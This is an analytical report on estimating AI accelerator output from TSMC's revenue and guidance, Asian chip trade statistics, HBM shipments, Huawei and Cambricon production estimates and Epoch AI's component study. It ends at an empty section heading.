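TSMC began volume production of 2 nm chips in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to 郑's *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (2026). The process accounted for 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TSMC (2026), and 8% in the third, according to 张. Measured by share of revenue, this ramp looks slower than earlier ones, but the shares aren't comparable because TSMC's total sales have grown so much. If wafer revenue is still about 86% of the total, the 8% share was worth about $3.2 billion, compared with about $2.2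 billion for the 20% share that 5 nm reached at the end of 2020.

The 2 nm share is so small that rounding makes its revenue growth hard to estimate. A reported 3% could be anything from 2.5% to 3.5%, so 2 nm revenue may have grown 2.5-fold or fourfold between the two quarters.

The 2 nm revenue also provides a first check on TSMC's new fabs. At a hypothetical $30,000 a wafer, $3.2 billion would be about 107,000 wafers in the quarter, or 36,000 a month, well below the estimated capacity of 87,000 a month at the end of 2026. The figures are compatible because wafers sold in the summer entered the fab in the spring or earlier, and TSMC was still adding capacity. In October, TSMC said it expected 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027, according to 张, faster than the 70% annual growth it had forecast in May.

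Little of this revenue is likely to come from AI accelerators. 권 reports that the iPhones Apple introduced in September 2026 use a 2 nm processor, and phones have usually been the first large market for a new process. Nvidia's first accelerator from the 5 nm family, the H100, reached customers about two years after 5 nm first brought in revenue. Rubin, its first on 3 nm, came three years after 3 nm did. The gap may be shorter for 2 nm, since AMD was expected to be among the first customers.

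### Finding AI in the figures

Epoch estimates that accelerators used only about a tenth of the world's most advanced wafers in 2025. In the last quarter, that would be about 110,000 of 1.09 million 3 nm and 5 nm wafers. Estimates of TSMC's 3 nm output alone range from 364,000 to 471,000 wafers, depending on the assumed price per wafer. That difference is almost as large as the number of wafers used for accelerators, so an error in the assumed price could obscure nearly all of them.

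TSMC's 5 nm revenue includes its 4 nm chips, and so Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI300 accelerators, according to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*. That should make it the most useful process line for tracking AI chip supply in 2024 and 2025, but it fell in three of those quarters while Nvidia's data-centre revenue kept rising. The largest drop was 7%, in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew about 21% in each of the two quarters when accelerators made from that quarter's wafers would have gone on sale.

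Even a major new product can be hard to see in a foundry's revenue split. Vera Rubin brought Nvidia $20 billion in the quarter to October 2026. If all of that came from accelerators at $50,000 each, Nvidia sold 400,000 of them. If each wafer cost $20,000 and held the processor dies for 18 accelerators, TSMC earned about $440 million from those dies, less than 4% of its quarterly 3 nm revenue at the time. The real number of accelerators is probably lower, because the $20 billion also includes other parts of the system.

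The split by market looks more promising at first. HPC brought in 57% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and phones 30%, according to TweakTown's *TSMC posts $33.1 billion for the quarter, its best quarter in history* (2025). A year later, HPC's share was 68% and phones' share was 21%. HPC revenue grew 68% over that year, from $18.9 billion to $31.8 billion, and accounted for about 95% of TSMC's revenue growth.

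HPC covers almost any powerful processor that isn't in a phone or a car. TweakTown lists desktop and laptop processors, game console chips and ordinary server processors as well as AI accelerators. TSMC said that AI accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage of its total revenue in 2025, which would be roughly a third of HPC revenue. Server processors also contributed to growth in 2026. Wei told analysts in July that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, were increasing demand for these processors, and that TSMC was working with customers to balance wafer supply between processors and accelerators.

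TSMC's phone revenue was about $9.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as a year earlier. Phones made up a smaller share of the total because TSMC's other revenue grew, so the drop in share doesn't prove that TSMC moved wafers from phones to AI. Phone makers may still have bought fewer wafers, since their newest chips use the more expensive 2 nm process.

Such a move could greatly increase accelerator output and barely affect the published figures. Suppose phone makers gave up 20,000 wafers at 3 nm in a quarter, and AI companies bought them for the same $20,000 each. Those wafers would be enough for 360,000 accelerators at the yields used above. TSMC's total revenue and its 3 nm revenue would not change, and only $400 million, less than 1% of the quarter's revenue, would move from phones to HPC.

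TSMC told analysts in July that it was shifting capacity between its 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm processes, and that rising component prices were hurting demand for consumer products. If phone sales weaken, AI companies may be able to get more wafers before any new fab opens. The fall in phone revenue and the rise in AI revenue would partly cancel out in TSMC's monthly figures. Analysts credited both AI and phone orders for September's record sales, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC posts record quarterly revenue, highest-ever September sales* (2026), but TSMC doesn't publish a monthly split showing how much each contributed.

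### TSMC's own figures for AI accelerators

TSMC gives a more direct measure of its AI revenue on some earnings calls, but only as a rough share of annual revenue or a growth rate. The table compares its forecasts with actual results.

| Date | Forecast | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | From about 6% of revenue to a low-teens percentage in five years | Mid-teens percentage in 2024 |
| April 2024 | Revenue to more than double in 2024 | It more than tripled |
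| January 2025 | Revenue to double in 2025 and grow by about 45% a year from 2024 to 2029 | Growth of perhaps 45% to 85% in 2025 |
| January 2026 | Growth in the mid-to-high 50s per cent a year from 2024 to 2029 | "It probably will be higher", Wei said in October |

TSMC's 2023 forecast for AI was far too low. Little more than a year later, AI's share of revenue had passed the level TSMC expected for 2028. TSMC has since changed its definition of AI revenue, so the shares aren't strictly comparable, but the change is too small to explain the error.

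The forecast for 2025 seems to have been too high. A mid-teens share of 2024 revenue of about $90 billion is $12.6 billion to $14.4 billion, and a high-teens share of 2025 revenue of $122 billion is $20.8 billion to $23.2 billion. Even growth from the lowest 2024 estimate to the highest 2025 estimate is 84%, below the forecast 100%. This is weaker evidence than a published figure would be, because TSMC never gave exact shares.

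At 45% annual growth, TSMC's AI revenue in 2029 would be 6.4 times its 2024 level, but at 57% it would be 9.5 times, so the company raised its forecast for 2029 by about half in a single year. In July 2026 it declined to give a new growth rate, and Wei said only that growth was "stronger than what we said before". EconoTimes reports that TSMC's AI revenue figure excludes server processors, so it should track accelerators more closely than HPC revenue does.

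TSMC bases these forecasts on what customers and cloud companies tell it, but discounts the total because some orders overlap. Wei told analysts that he believes each customer is telling the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth." This discount may be one reason TSMC's early forecasts were too low.

Dividing TSMC's AI revenue by a wafer price would overestimate the number of wafers about threefold. A tenth of the world's 3 nm and 5 nm wafers in 2025 would have cost only about $7 billion, less than a third of the AI revenue that TSMC's statements imply. Packaging probably accounts for much of the difference. TSMC earned about $17 billion that year from work outside wafer revenue, and AI accelerators use most of its CoWoS capacity. TSMC's AI revenue also includes controllers for HBM and accelerators from companies that Epoch doesn't track.

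### Taiwanese foundries and the world chip market

Before the AI boom, analysts used Taiwanese foundry sales to forecast the whole chip industry. Chip designers need finished wafers before they can sell chips, so foundry sales should fall before chip sales do. *2018 and 2019 Global Electronic Supply Chain Forecasts* (Custer, July 2018) reported that the combined sales of 14 Taiwan-listed companies, including TSMC, had dropped sharply in June. Custer called this total a historically useful leading indicator and warned that continued weakness might signal "an imminent chip slowdown".

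TSMC's revenue rose 8.1% in the next quarter to $8.49 billion, according to TSMC (2018). Foundry sales had not stayed weak, so by Custer's condition the danger had passed. But world chip sales peaked that autumn and fell 12% in 2019. Someone who ignored the condition and treated the initial weakness as a warning would have had about four months' notice.

This was probably more luck than skill. Memory sales fell by about a third in 2019, which caused most of the slump, but TSMC doesn't make ordinary memory chips. Its own sales began to fall only later. The growth rates reported by TSMC (2019) imply revenue of about $7.75 billion in the second quarter of 2019, 9% below the third quarter of 2018.

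The recovery is better evidence for the indicator. By the third quarter of 2019, TSMC's revenue was 10.7% higher than a year earlier, while world chip sales didn't return to annual growth until early 2020. But TSMC was also gaining business with its new 7 nm process, and one recovery isn't enough to establish a rule.

Memory makes the indicator even less useful in 2026. TSMC expects its revenue to grow about 44%, while the latest WSTS figures imply that world chip sales will more than double. Custer Consulting Group found a similar weakening in the circuit board market, where the correlation between a survey of factory activity and board revenue fell from 0.85 to 0.31. It fell because boards for AI servers are more complex and expensive, so revenue can now rise quickly without any increase in the number of boards.

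### How far ahead foundry revenue runs

The lead time for finished accelerators depends on which of TSMC's figures a forecaster uses. The table applies Epoch's 10-week lag to the figures TSMC published in October and November 2026.

| Figure | Wafers sold | Accelerators go on sale | Warning at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly sales, 10 November | October | 10 December to 9 January | 4 to 9 weeks |
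| Quarterly split, 15 October | July to September | 9 September to 9 December | None for the first, 8 weeks for the last |
| Guidance, 15 October | October to December | 10 December to 11 March | 8 to 21 weeks |

Guidance gives the earliest signal, and it has been accurate. The next table compares five of TSMC's quarterly forecasts with the results, in billions of dollars. The forecasts come from TSMC (2020), TSMC (2023), TSMC (2024) and the 2025 and 2026 releases cited above.

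| Quarter | Previous quarter | Guidance | Result | Result compared with midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2020 | 12.1 | 12.4–12.7 | 12.7 | +1% |
| Fourth, 2023 | 17.3 | 18.8–19.6 | 19.6 | +2% |
| Fourth, 2024 | 23.5 | 26.1–26.9 | 26.9 | +1% |
| Fourth, 2025 | 33.1 | 32.2–33.4 | 33.7 | +3% |
| Third, 2026 | 40.2 | 44.6–45.8 | 46.7 | +3% |

Revenue was above the midpoint of guidance every time, by an average of about 2%. The guidance has a skill of 0.75 relative to a forecast of no change from the previous quarter, although that forecast would have been closer in the fourth quarter of 2025. A forecaster could probably improve on the guidance by adding 2% to the midpoint.

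TSMC's guidance is this accurate partly because nearly all the wafers it will sell by the end of December are already in production when it publishes the figure in mid-October. Its annual forecasts, which also cover wafers it has not started, are much less accurate. In January 2026 TSMC expected close to 30% growth for the year, and by October it expected about 44%.

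## Trade statistics for memory, chips and equipment

TSMC's monthly sales combine all its products and customers in one figure. Customs offices publish more detail, because exporters have to declare each shipment's contents, value, weight and destination. HBM and processor dies often cross several borders on their way into a server, so they appear in the trade statistics of South Korea, Taiwan and other countries.

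Imports of chipmaking machines come well before new output, while exports of finished accelerators and servers only confirm output that has already happened. The table uses the installation times of recent fabs and Epoch AI's eight-week lag for packaging.

| Trade flow | What it shows | Time before accelerators go on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Imports of chipmaking machines | New capacity | 8 to 21 months |
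| Exports of HBM | Memory on its way to packaging | About 8 weeks |
| Exports of accelerators | Output | Little or none |
| Exports of AI servers | Accelerators already sold and installed | None |

### What the product codes cover

The Harmonized System, an international list of traded goods, gives each product a six-digit code, and countries can add their own digits. None of the codes below covers only AI hardware.

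| Product | Closest code | What else the code covers |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 8542.32.3000 in Korea: multichip memory | Memory packages for phones |
| Accelerator packages | 8542.31: processors and controllers | Processors for phones, PCs and cars |
| Accelerator boards | 8473.30: computer parts | Memory modules and ordinary circuit boards |
| AI servers | 8471.50: processing units | Ordinary servers and desktop computers |
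| Lithography machines | 8486.20: machines for making chips | Etching, deposition and other machines |

The Korean memory code is the narrowest of these. Customs officers record goods under it in both units and kilograms, according to Treayo's tariff lookup page *What is the Korea import tariff for HS 85423230 (Multichip integrated circuits)?*. The same accelerator can appear under three of the other codes, as a processor, then as part of a board, then inside a server, so adding the codes together would count it three times.

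The broad categories in press releases can also mislead. South Korea's computer exports rose 410% in the year to November 2026. Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026) attributes the rise to solid-state drives, which store data. Readers who saw only the category name could mistake the rise for a boom in AI servers.

A broad trade code can be more useful when imports are split by partner country. The Netherlands supplied 26.0% of South Korea's imports of chipmaking machines in 2025, Japan 23.7% and the United States 16.9%, according to Bank of Korea figures in Financial News' *AI Reshapes the Semiconductor Export Map* (2026). Most of the Dutch machines probably came from ASML, so a jump in imports from the Netherlands suggests new lithography capacity even if the code doesn't separate lithography from etching.

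Aicel, a Korean data company, tracks exports of multichip packages from Icheon and Cheongju, where SK hynix has its main plants. These exports are a reasonable proxy for the company's HBM sales. Korean export data don't cover Micron, which had 18% of the HBM market by revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited in *How semiconductors powered South Korea’s $1tr export milestone* (Jo, 2026).

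### South Korea's 10-day and 20-day figures

South Korea publishes trade figures unusually quickly. Export figures for the first 10 days of a month come out on about the 11th, figures for the first 20 days on about the 21st, and full-month figures on the 1st of the next month. Taiwan's finance ministry publishes its full-month figures about a week later.

The next table shows how well the early figures predicted South Korea's chip exports in November 2026. The full-month estimates are three times the 10-day figure and 1.5 times the 20-day figure. The 10-day figure comes from EconoTimes' *South Korea Sets First 10-Day November Export Record as Chip Shipments Surge* (2026), which gives chips' share of total exports, and the 20-day figure from Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports more than double in 1st 20 days of November* (2026).

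| Period | Published | Chip exports | Projection for the month | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 November | 11 November | $16.6 billion | $49.9 billion | −21% |
| 1–20 November | 23 November | $38.5 billion | $57.7 billion | −8% |
| Whole month | 1 December | $63.0 billion | | |

Adjusting for working days, as forecasters often do, made the projection worse in this case. The first 20 days contained 16 of the month's 23 working days, which gives a projection of $55.3 billion, 12% too low. Exporters shipped about $3.5 billion of chips per working day after the 20th, compared with $2.4 billion up to then. Applying the 20-day growth rate of 294% to the previous November's exports would have given a projection 8% too high.

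If HBM that left Korea in those 20 days went straight into packaging, the accelerators would go on sale between about 27 December and 15 January. The 20-day figure would then give five to seven and a half weeks' warning. But that figure covers every kind of chip, so a forecaster would still need the multichip data to estimate how much of it was HBM.

### Korean memory shipments to Taiwan

South Korea's memory shipments to Taiwan are probably the best indicator of AI chip supply in these statistics, because SK hynix sends high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to TSMC, which packages it with Nvidia's processor dies. The values in the table are South Korea's total chip exports multiplied by Taiwan's share of them. The figures come from Financial News, TrendForce and AMRO (2026), a research organisation that monitors Asian economies. The 2024 share covers January to November.

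| Year | Korean chip exports | Taiwan's share | Implied exports to Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $129.2 billion | 9.0% | $11.6 billion |
| 2024 | $141.9 billion | 14.5% | $20.6 billion |
| 2025 | $173.4 billion | 19.9% | $34.5 billion |

Exports to Taiwan show the direction of the AI boom much better than its size. They tripled in three years, while Nvidia's annual data-centre revenue rose about 13-fold over roughly the same period. The export figures also include ordinary memory for phones and PCs, which made early growth in HBM look small.

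Trade statistics were also late to show that the AI chip ramp had begun. South Korea's memory exports to Taiwan rose 225.7% in the first half of 2024 to $4.26 billion, compared with 88.7% for all Korean memory exports, according to Gulf Today's *Korea's memory chip exports to Taiwan up 225% in H1* (2024). That report appeared in August 2024, but Nvidia's data-centre revenue had already more than tripled in the year to January 2024.

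#### The false alarm of January 2025

The monthly figures are timelier but much noisier. In January 2025, Korean exports of multichip packages to Taiwan fell 51.1% from the previous month to $994 million, according to Chiang and Strom's *SK Hynix, Samsung see exports of multi-chip packages fall in January 2025*. If all of these exports were HBM at $15 a gigabyte, December's shipments could have supplied about 700,000 of Nvidia's B200 accelerators and January's only 345,000.

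Taken literally, that would have implied that accelerator sales would halve by spring, but Nvidia's data-centre revenue kept rising. The Asia Business Daily reported that Korean chip exports to Taiwan were 81.1% higher in January to October 2025 than a year earlier, and DIGITIMES found that exports of multichip packages were still rising sharply in August.

Fewer working days explain part of the January drop. SK hynix's multichip exports to all countries fell 29.8% from December, but only 19.3% after adjusting for working days. Samsung's fell 62.3%. Industry observers expected Samsung's HBM supply to halve in the first quarter, and the company blamed export restrictions and customers waiting for improved products. HBM sales did fall, but by much less than the Taiwan figure, and the fall did not reduce Nvidia's sales. Epoch estimates that the world HBM market shrank only 13% that quarter.

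SK hynix's exports to all destinations fell by about $550 million, while Korea's exports to Taiwan fell by about $1.04 billion. Unless SK hynix redirected Taiwan-bound shipments to other countries, nearly half of the Taiwan drop must have come from other producers, probably mostly Samsung. The Taiwan series therefore doesn't measure only memory for Nvidia.

#### Shipments in 2026

The link with Taiwan strengthened in 2026. *Korea's chip exposure to US tech giants deepens* (Im, 2026) cites a Bank of Korea report that Taiwan took 50% of the memory SK hynix exported from Icheon and Cheongju over the past year. South Korea's exports of all goods to Taiwan rose 149.7% from a year earlier in the first 20 days of November (The Korea Times, *Exports more than double in 1st 20 days of November*, 2026).

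Taiwan's exports also rose, from $82.4 billion in August (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's August exports hit record high on AI-related demand*, 2026) to $87.2 billion in September and $96.8 billion in October. Two technology categories made up 83% of October's total, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan’s October Exports Set Record at US$96.76 Billion as Tech Shipments Surge* (2026). Some of October's accelerators and servers could have contained HBM that left Korea in August, which fits the expected order of events.

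That order is certain from how accelerators are made, but the published totals don't show a reliable lead of a particular number of weeks. Taiwan's exports had by then risen year on year for 36 months in a row, so there was no recent downturn in which to test for one. In October, imports grew 75.1% and exports 58.9%. This could mean that Taiwanese companies were stocking up on parts to raise output, or only that Korean memory had become more expensive.

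### Prices, routes and stockpiles

Customs values rise with prices even if the number of chips stays the same. South Korea's chip exports in November 2026 were worth 3.65 times as much as a year earlier. That could mean 20% more chips at about three times the average price, or 50% more chips at about 2.4 times the price.

Most of the increase in South Korea's chip exports probably comes from higher prices, as with world memory revenue. The country's imports of chipmaking machines rose by a double-digit percentage in the first 20 days of November, while its chip exports nearly quadrupled. Four memory-related products accounted for about 77% of the increase in South Korea's total exports between 2023 and the year to June 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (2026).

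China's customs data show the effect more directly because they record the number of chips as well as their value. In January and February 2026, the value of China's chip exports rose 72.6% and the number of chips rose 13.7%, according to Tom's Hardware's *China claims chip exports nearly doubled to $177 billion*, so the average value per chip rose 52%. Exported chips averaged only about $0.99 each in the first half of the year. Most were therefore cheap chips, and a forecaster could not treat the increase as a rise in accelerator output.

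Price changes distorted export values less a few months earlier. In August 2025, an index of chip exports from five Asian economies rose 27.3% in value and 26.2% in volume from a year earlier, according to Oxford Economics' *Asia Chip Export Index* (2025). A forecaster who relied on that close match to estimate volume from value in 2026 would have made large errors.

Weight only partly corrects for price changes. If the value of memory exports doubles and their weight rises 20%, the value per kilogram rises 67%. That rise could come from higher prices or from a shift from ordinary memory to HBM, which is worth much more per kilogram. A forecaster needs a separate estimate of HBM prices to tell the difference.

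#### The next stop is not the final customer

Customs data usually show where a shipment goes next, which may not be where the buyer is. American customers provided 69% of SK hynix's revenue in 2025, but 91% of the memory exported from its two main sites over the past year went to Taiwan, China and Hong Kong. According to the Bank of Korea report, much of the HBM sent to Taiwan ends up in the United States.

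These routes can change without any change in output. In September, the Korean news site Busan Haps (2026) reported on another Bank of Korea study, which found that 18.6% of Korean chips bound for the United States now passed through Southeast Asia and 17.0% through China. China's share had previously been larger. A forecaster who watched only exports to China could have mistaken the rerouting for weaker demand.

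Goods that cross several borders also inflate the totals. The $4,320 of HBM in one of Nvidia's B300 accelerators counts as a Korean export, then again as part of the roughly $40,000 accelerator when it leaves Taiwan. China's figures similarly include the full value of chips that companies import for packaging or testing and then re-export.

#### HBM stockpiling in late 2024

The amount of HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled before the American export controls of December 2024 is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that 38% of the HBM supplied in the last quarter of 2024 did not go into accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google or Amazon. This unexplained share was worth $2.8 billion in a market of about $7.5 billion that quarter. It could reflect purchases by smaller chip designers and errors in Epoch's estimates as well as Chinese stockpiling.

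South Korea's chip exports to China then fell, as one would expect after a rush to stockpile. They were 22.5% lower in January 2025 than a year earlier and 31.8% lower in February, according to SemiMedia (2025). The February figure is stronger evidence because that month had more working days than February 2024, when the Lunar New Year holiday fell in February rather than January. However, these figures cover all chips, so weak demand for ordinary memory could also have contributed.

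Exports to China later rose to $14.8 billion in the first 25 days of October 2026, 331% more than a year earlier (Zhang, 2026, *South Korea's exports to China surge 133.6% in October*). The prices of ordinary memory had risen so much that this increase doesn't show that China was importing restricted HBM again.

The US government can get much better information than the public has. Under one exception to the HBM rules, an exporter must confirm that the number of packaged chips it gets back matches the number of HBM items sent for packaging. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, can ask for these records, but they do not appear in trade statistics.

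### Asian exports and the world chip cycle

Economists have long used Korean chip exports to judge where the world chip market is heading. In spring 2019, the European Central Bank's *What the maturing tech cycle signals for the global economy* described them as a common leading indicator and noted that they had begun to stabilise. The bank thought a soft landing was the most likely outcome. World chip sales did not return to annual growth until early 2020, so this stabilisation did not mean that a recovery was close.

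Oxford Economics describes its index, which covers Taiwan, South Korea, China, Japan and Singapore, as an early sign of peaks and troughs in the chip cycle, but does not give a measured lead in months. Part of the index's advantage is that these economies publish export data before WSTS publishes world chip sales, so forecasters learn sooner about sales that have mostly already happened.

A short lead makes sense because an export is usually also a sale. Korean memory exported in November counts toward world chip sales at about the same time, but the accelerators containing it may not go on sale until January, so Korean exports can lead accelerator sales without leading the whole chip market.

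Share prices may move earlier than either. Taiwan's electronics share index tends to peak and bottom out at least a month before five Southeast Asian countries report the corresponding changes in trade, according to CEIC's *Taiwan tech stocks are a leading indicator for trade figures in ASEAN*. Some of that lead is the time it takes to publish trade data. The comparison covers exports of all goods from those countries and includes no count of false alarms, so it is weak evidence of how well either series would predict AI chip supply.

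### Huawei's Ascend accelerators

China's AI chip production is the hardest to estimate from trade statistics. Huawei's Ascend accelerators, the country's leading domestic design, never appear as exports when they are made and used in China. Outsiders can look only for imports of machines, memory and processor dies. Their estimates differ widely, and they have no company figure to check them against.

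The table shows the estimates for 2025 collected by Epoch AI. The 910B is the older model, and the 910C combines two processor dies in one package.

| Estimator | 910B | 910C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| Bloomberg | | about 300,000 | |
| US Commerce Department | | | 200,000 |
| Epoch's best estimate | about 200,000 | about 600,000 | about 800,000 |

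SemiAnalysis' and Bernstein's estimates of the number of accelerators differ by 15%, but the number of dies needed to make them differs by 39%, at 1.46 million for SemiAnalysis and 1.05 million for Bernstein. The disagreement is mainly about how quickly Huawei switched to the 910C. Epoch favours SemiAnalysis' estimate because it is much more detailed and SemiAnalysis specialises in chips. Those are reasons to trust the method, but they don't show that the result is correct.

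Epoch suggests that the Commerce Department's figure could cover only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. Until the US tightened its export controls, Huawei also used imported HBM and processor dies made by TSMC. If 200,000 accelerators were entirely Chinese and another 600,000 used imported parts, the department and SemiAnalysis could both be right.

The estimates for 2024 were closer together, with one exception. SemiAnalysis and Bernstein each put 910B output at 450,000, and the Chinese news site 36kr reported about 400,000 shipments, but the Financial Times gave 200,000. SemiAnalysis also estimated output of about 50,000 for the new 910C. The agreement among three estimates is some evidence for the higher 910B figure, but outsiders can't tell whether those estimates came from independent sources.

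Epoch's best estimate of Huawei's output in 2025 is equal in computing power to 530,000 of Nvidia's H100s, with a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000. At the same conversion rates, Bernstein's figures would equal about 390,000 H100s, and the Commerce Department's at most 153,000. Both are below Epoch's range, so that range doesn't reflect how widely the estimates differ.

#### What the imports can show

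Equipment imports are a poor way to choose between these estimates. Suppose Chinese fabs made all 1.4 million dies in Epoch's best estimate and got 30 working dies from each wafer. They would need about 47,000 wafers, or 3,900 a month for a year. At $400 million per thousand wafers of monthly capacity, the equipment would cost about $1.6 billion.

This is about 1% of the $165.9 billion that SEMI (2026) expected chipmakers worldwide to spend on equipment in 2026, with China as the largest destination. On the same assumptions, the equipment needed to make 200,000 accelerators would cost roughly $0.2 billion to $0.4 billion, depending on the mix of models. The difference between the highest and lowest output estimates would therefore be hard to detect in China's total equipment imports, most of which go to factories making other chips.

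The timing of equipment imports is also an unreliable indicator of production, because machines can be stockpiled. TSMC's dies would have increased Huawei's output without any new machines in China, and they would have appeared in customs data only as processors, mixed with those for phones and computers.

HBM trade data provide a more useful check. A 910C needs about 128 gigabytes of HBM and a 910B about 64, so the chips in Epoch's best estimate for 2025 would have needed about 90 million gigabytes. At $15 a gigabyte, the $2.8 billion of unexplained HBM from late 2024 would have contained about 190 million gigabytes. Even if Huawei received only half of that, it would have had enough for 2025.

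The HBM figures are therefore consistent with SemiAnalysis' high estimate but don't confirm it. They show how many accelerators the memory could have supported. Huawei may have made fewer, because it could have saved some of the memory for 2026, and other Chinese designers could have bought much of it.

A teardown, in which engineers open an accelerator and identify its parts, could show whether it used TSMC dies or foreign HBM. That would help test Epoch's explanation for the Commerce Department's low number. Teardowns of a few accelerators could not show how many Huawei made in total. Finding a TSMC die also would not prove that TSMC was still supplying Huawei, since the die could have come from an old stockpile.

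#### Comparing Huawei with Cambricon

Sales are easier to estimate for Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, because it discloses more. It reported that it produced 127,673 chips in 2025 and sold 117,436. After excluding small chips for other devices, Epoch estimates that Cambricon sold about 110,000 of its main accelerator, the Siyuan 590, up from 25,000 in 2024.

The 2024 figure agrees with outside estimates of 25,000 to 26,000, but the match is not conclusive because Epoch derived its estimate of 25,042 from the company's total production, which may also have included the smaller chips. The 2025 total is more useful because it limits how many accelerators Cambricon could have sold. Huawei provides no comparable limit, so an estimate of its volume could be wrong by hundreds of thousands of units without contradicting a published company figure.

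#### Estimates for 2026

The available figures for 2026 are for planned rather than actual output. Bloomberg reported that Huawei intended to double 910C production from an estimated 300,000 in 2025, which implies about 600,000 in 2026. If SemiAnalysis is right, Huawei had already made more than that in 2025. The reported doubling is therefore useful only to a forecaster who knows which 2025 figure it started from.

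Bloomberg also reported that Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026, about 4.5 times its estimated 2025 sales. The company expected up to 300,000 to be the Siyuan 590 or its successor, the 690, which was not due to enter large-scale production until the second half of the year. Counting the full target as 2026 output assumes that both the expansion and the new product go to plan.

Huawei is also developing its own HBM, according to *Huawei, Kioxia challenge Samsung, SK hynix's HBM dominance* (Jie, 2026). If it succeeds, imported memory will no longer limit how many Ascends it can make. Korean exports and Chinese stockpiles would then be less useful for estimating Huawei's output, and forecasters would need more information about memory plants inside China.

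## Combining the indicators into a forecast of AI chip output

Accelerator output depends on whichever input is scarcest: processor dies, packaging or HBM. To combine the indicators, a forecaster can work out how many accelerators each input would allow on its own and take the smallest number:

accelerators = the smallest of (W × a × n × y × q), (P × b × k × q) and (M × c × q ÷ g)

The first term is the limit set by logic wafers, the second by packaging and the third by memory.

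| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| W | Logic wafers that foundries complete in the period |
| P | Wafers that CoWoS lines can process in the period |
| M | Gigabytes of HBM that memory makers produce in the period |
| a, b, c | The largest share of W, P and M that accelerators can get |
| n | Sets of processor dies on each logic wafer |
| k | Packages on each CoWoS wafer |
| g | Gigabytes of HBM in each accelerator |
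| y | Die yield |
| q | Packaging yield |

Packaging yield appears in all three terms because a failed package ruins the dies and memory inside it. A higher yield therefore raises output without changing which input is scarcest.

The shares a, b and c are the most that accelerators could use, which may be more than they used in the past. Even if accelerators used only a tenth of the logic wafers last year, their makers might be able to get a third next year by outbidding phone makers. Accelerators already use nearly all HBM, so their share of it has much less room to grow.

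### Epoch AI's component study

Epoch AI's component study runs this calculation in reverse, starting with the chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon have already made. Epoch AI describes three steps:

1. Estimate how many chips of each type the designers produced each quarter. The starting point is sales, with adjustments for manufacturing lags, inventory and chips that export controls left unsold.
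2. Convert those chips into logic wafers, CoWoS wafers and HBM, using each chip's specifications and yields.
3. Divide the result by the estimated world supply of each input.

Many of the inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI runs the model 10,000 times. Each run draws a value for every uncertain yield, price and capacity from a range. The middle 90% of results form the published interval. In an earlier version of the study, Epoch AI drew each value independently, which lets errors cancel out. If the errors tend to go the same way, for example because the same analysts supplied several of the prices, the true uncertainty is wider.

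The table compares the June 2026 version with the earlier one.

| Input | Four designers' share, 2025 | Same, earlier version | Nvidia's share, 2024 | Nvidia's share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM, by value | About 90% | Over 90% | 46% | 69% |
| CoWoS | 87% | Over 90% | 53% | 59% |
| Advanced logic wafers | 10% | About 12% | 5% | 7% |

The two versions differ mostly in their supply figures. The earlier one assumed a lag of 16 weeks, rather than 10, between making the logic wafers and selling the chips, so it compared the chips with an earlier and smaller supply of about 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. The later version's quarterly figures add up to 3.8 million. Both 12% of the earlier version's total and 10% of the later version's are roughly 400,000 wafers.

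The quarterly figures show the shortage moving from CoWoS to HBM. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, then 83% to 86% for the rest of 2025 as TSMC expanded capacity. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% at the end of 2025.

Epoch checked its results against outside estimates of how many CoWoS wafers each designer used.

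| Designer and year | Epoch's estimate | Outside estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 (JPMorgan) | −3% |
| AMD, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 (JPMorgan) | +9% |
| AMD, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 (JPMorgan) | +6% |
| Google, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 (JPMorgan) | −27% |
| Google, 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 (JPMorgan) | −16% |
| Google, 2025 | 81,000 | 80,000 (Global Semi Research) | +1% |

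JPMorgan's figures for Google are actually for Broadcom, which handles production of Google's TPUs and also makes chips for other customers, so part of that gap may not be an error. For HBM, TrendForce put Nvidia's 2025 share at 68%, close to Epoch's 69%.

Another check is that designers can't consume more than the world produces. For all of 2025, almost none of the 10,000 draws exceeded supply for CoWoS, and about 5% did for HBM. Estimates for single quarters are less reliable. In the first quarter of 2025, when designers' estimated share of CoWoS supply was 99%, many draws implied more CoWoS use than supply.

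Nvidia's shipment figures have also provided one direct test of the chip counts behind the study. Nvidia said it had shipped 3 million Blackwells and 4 million Hoppers outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI had estimated 2.54 million Blackwells and 4.3 million Hoppers from revenue. At 16 packages per wafer, the 460,000 Blackwells missing from the estimate would have used about 29,000 CoWoS wafers. Adding those wafers would raise the four designers' share in 2025 from 87% to about 91%, although correcting the overestimate of Hoppers would offset part of the increase.

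### The scarcest input in late 2026

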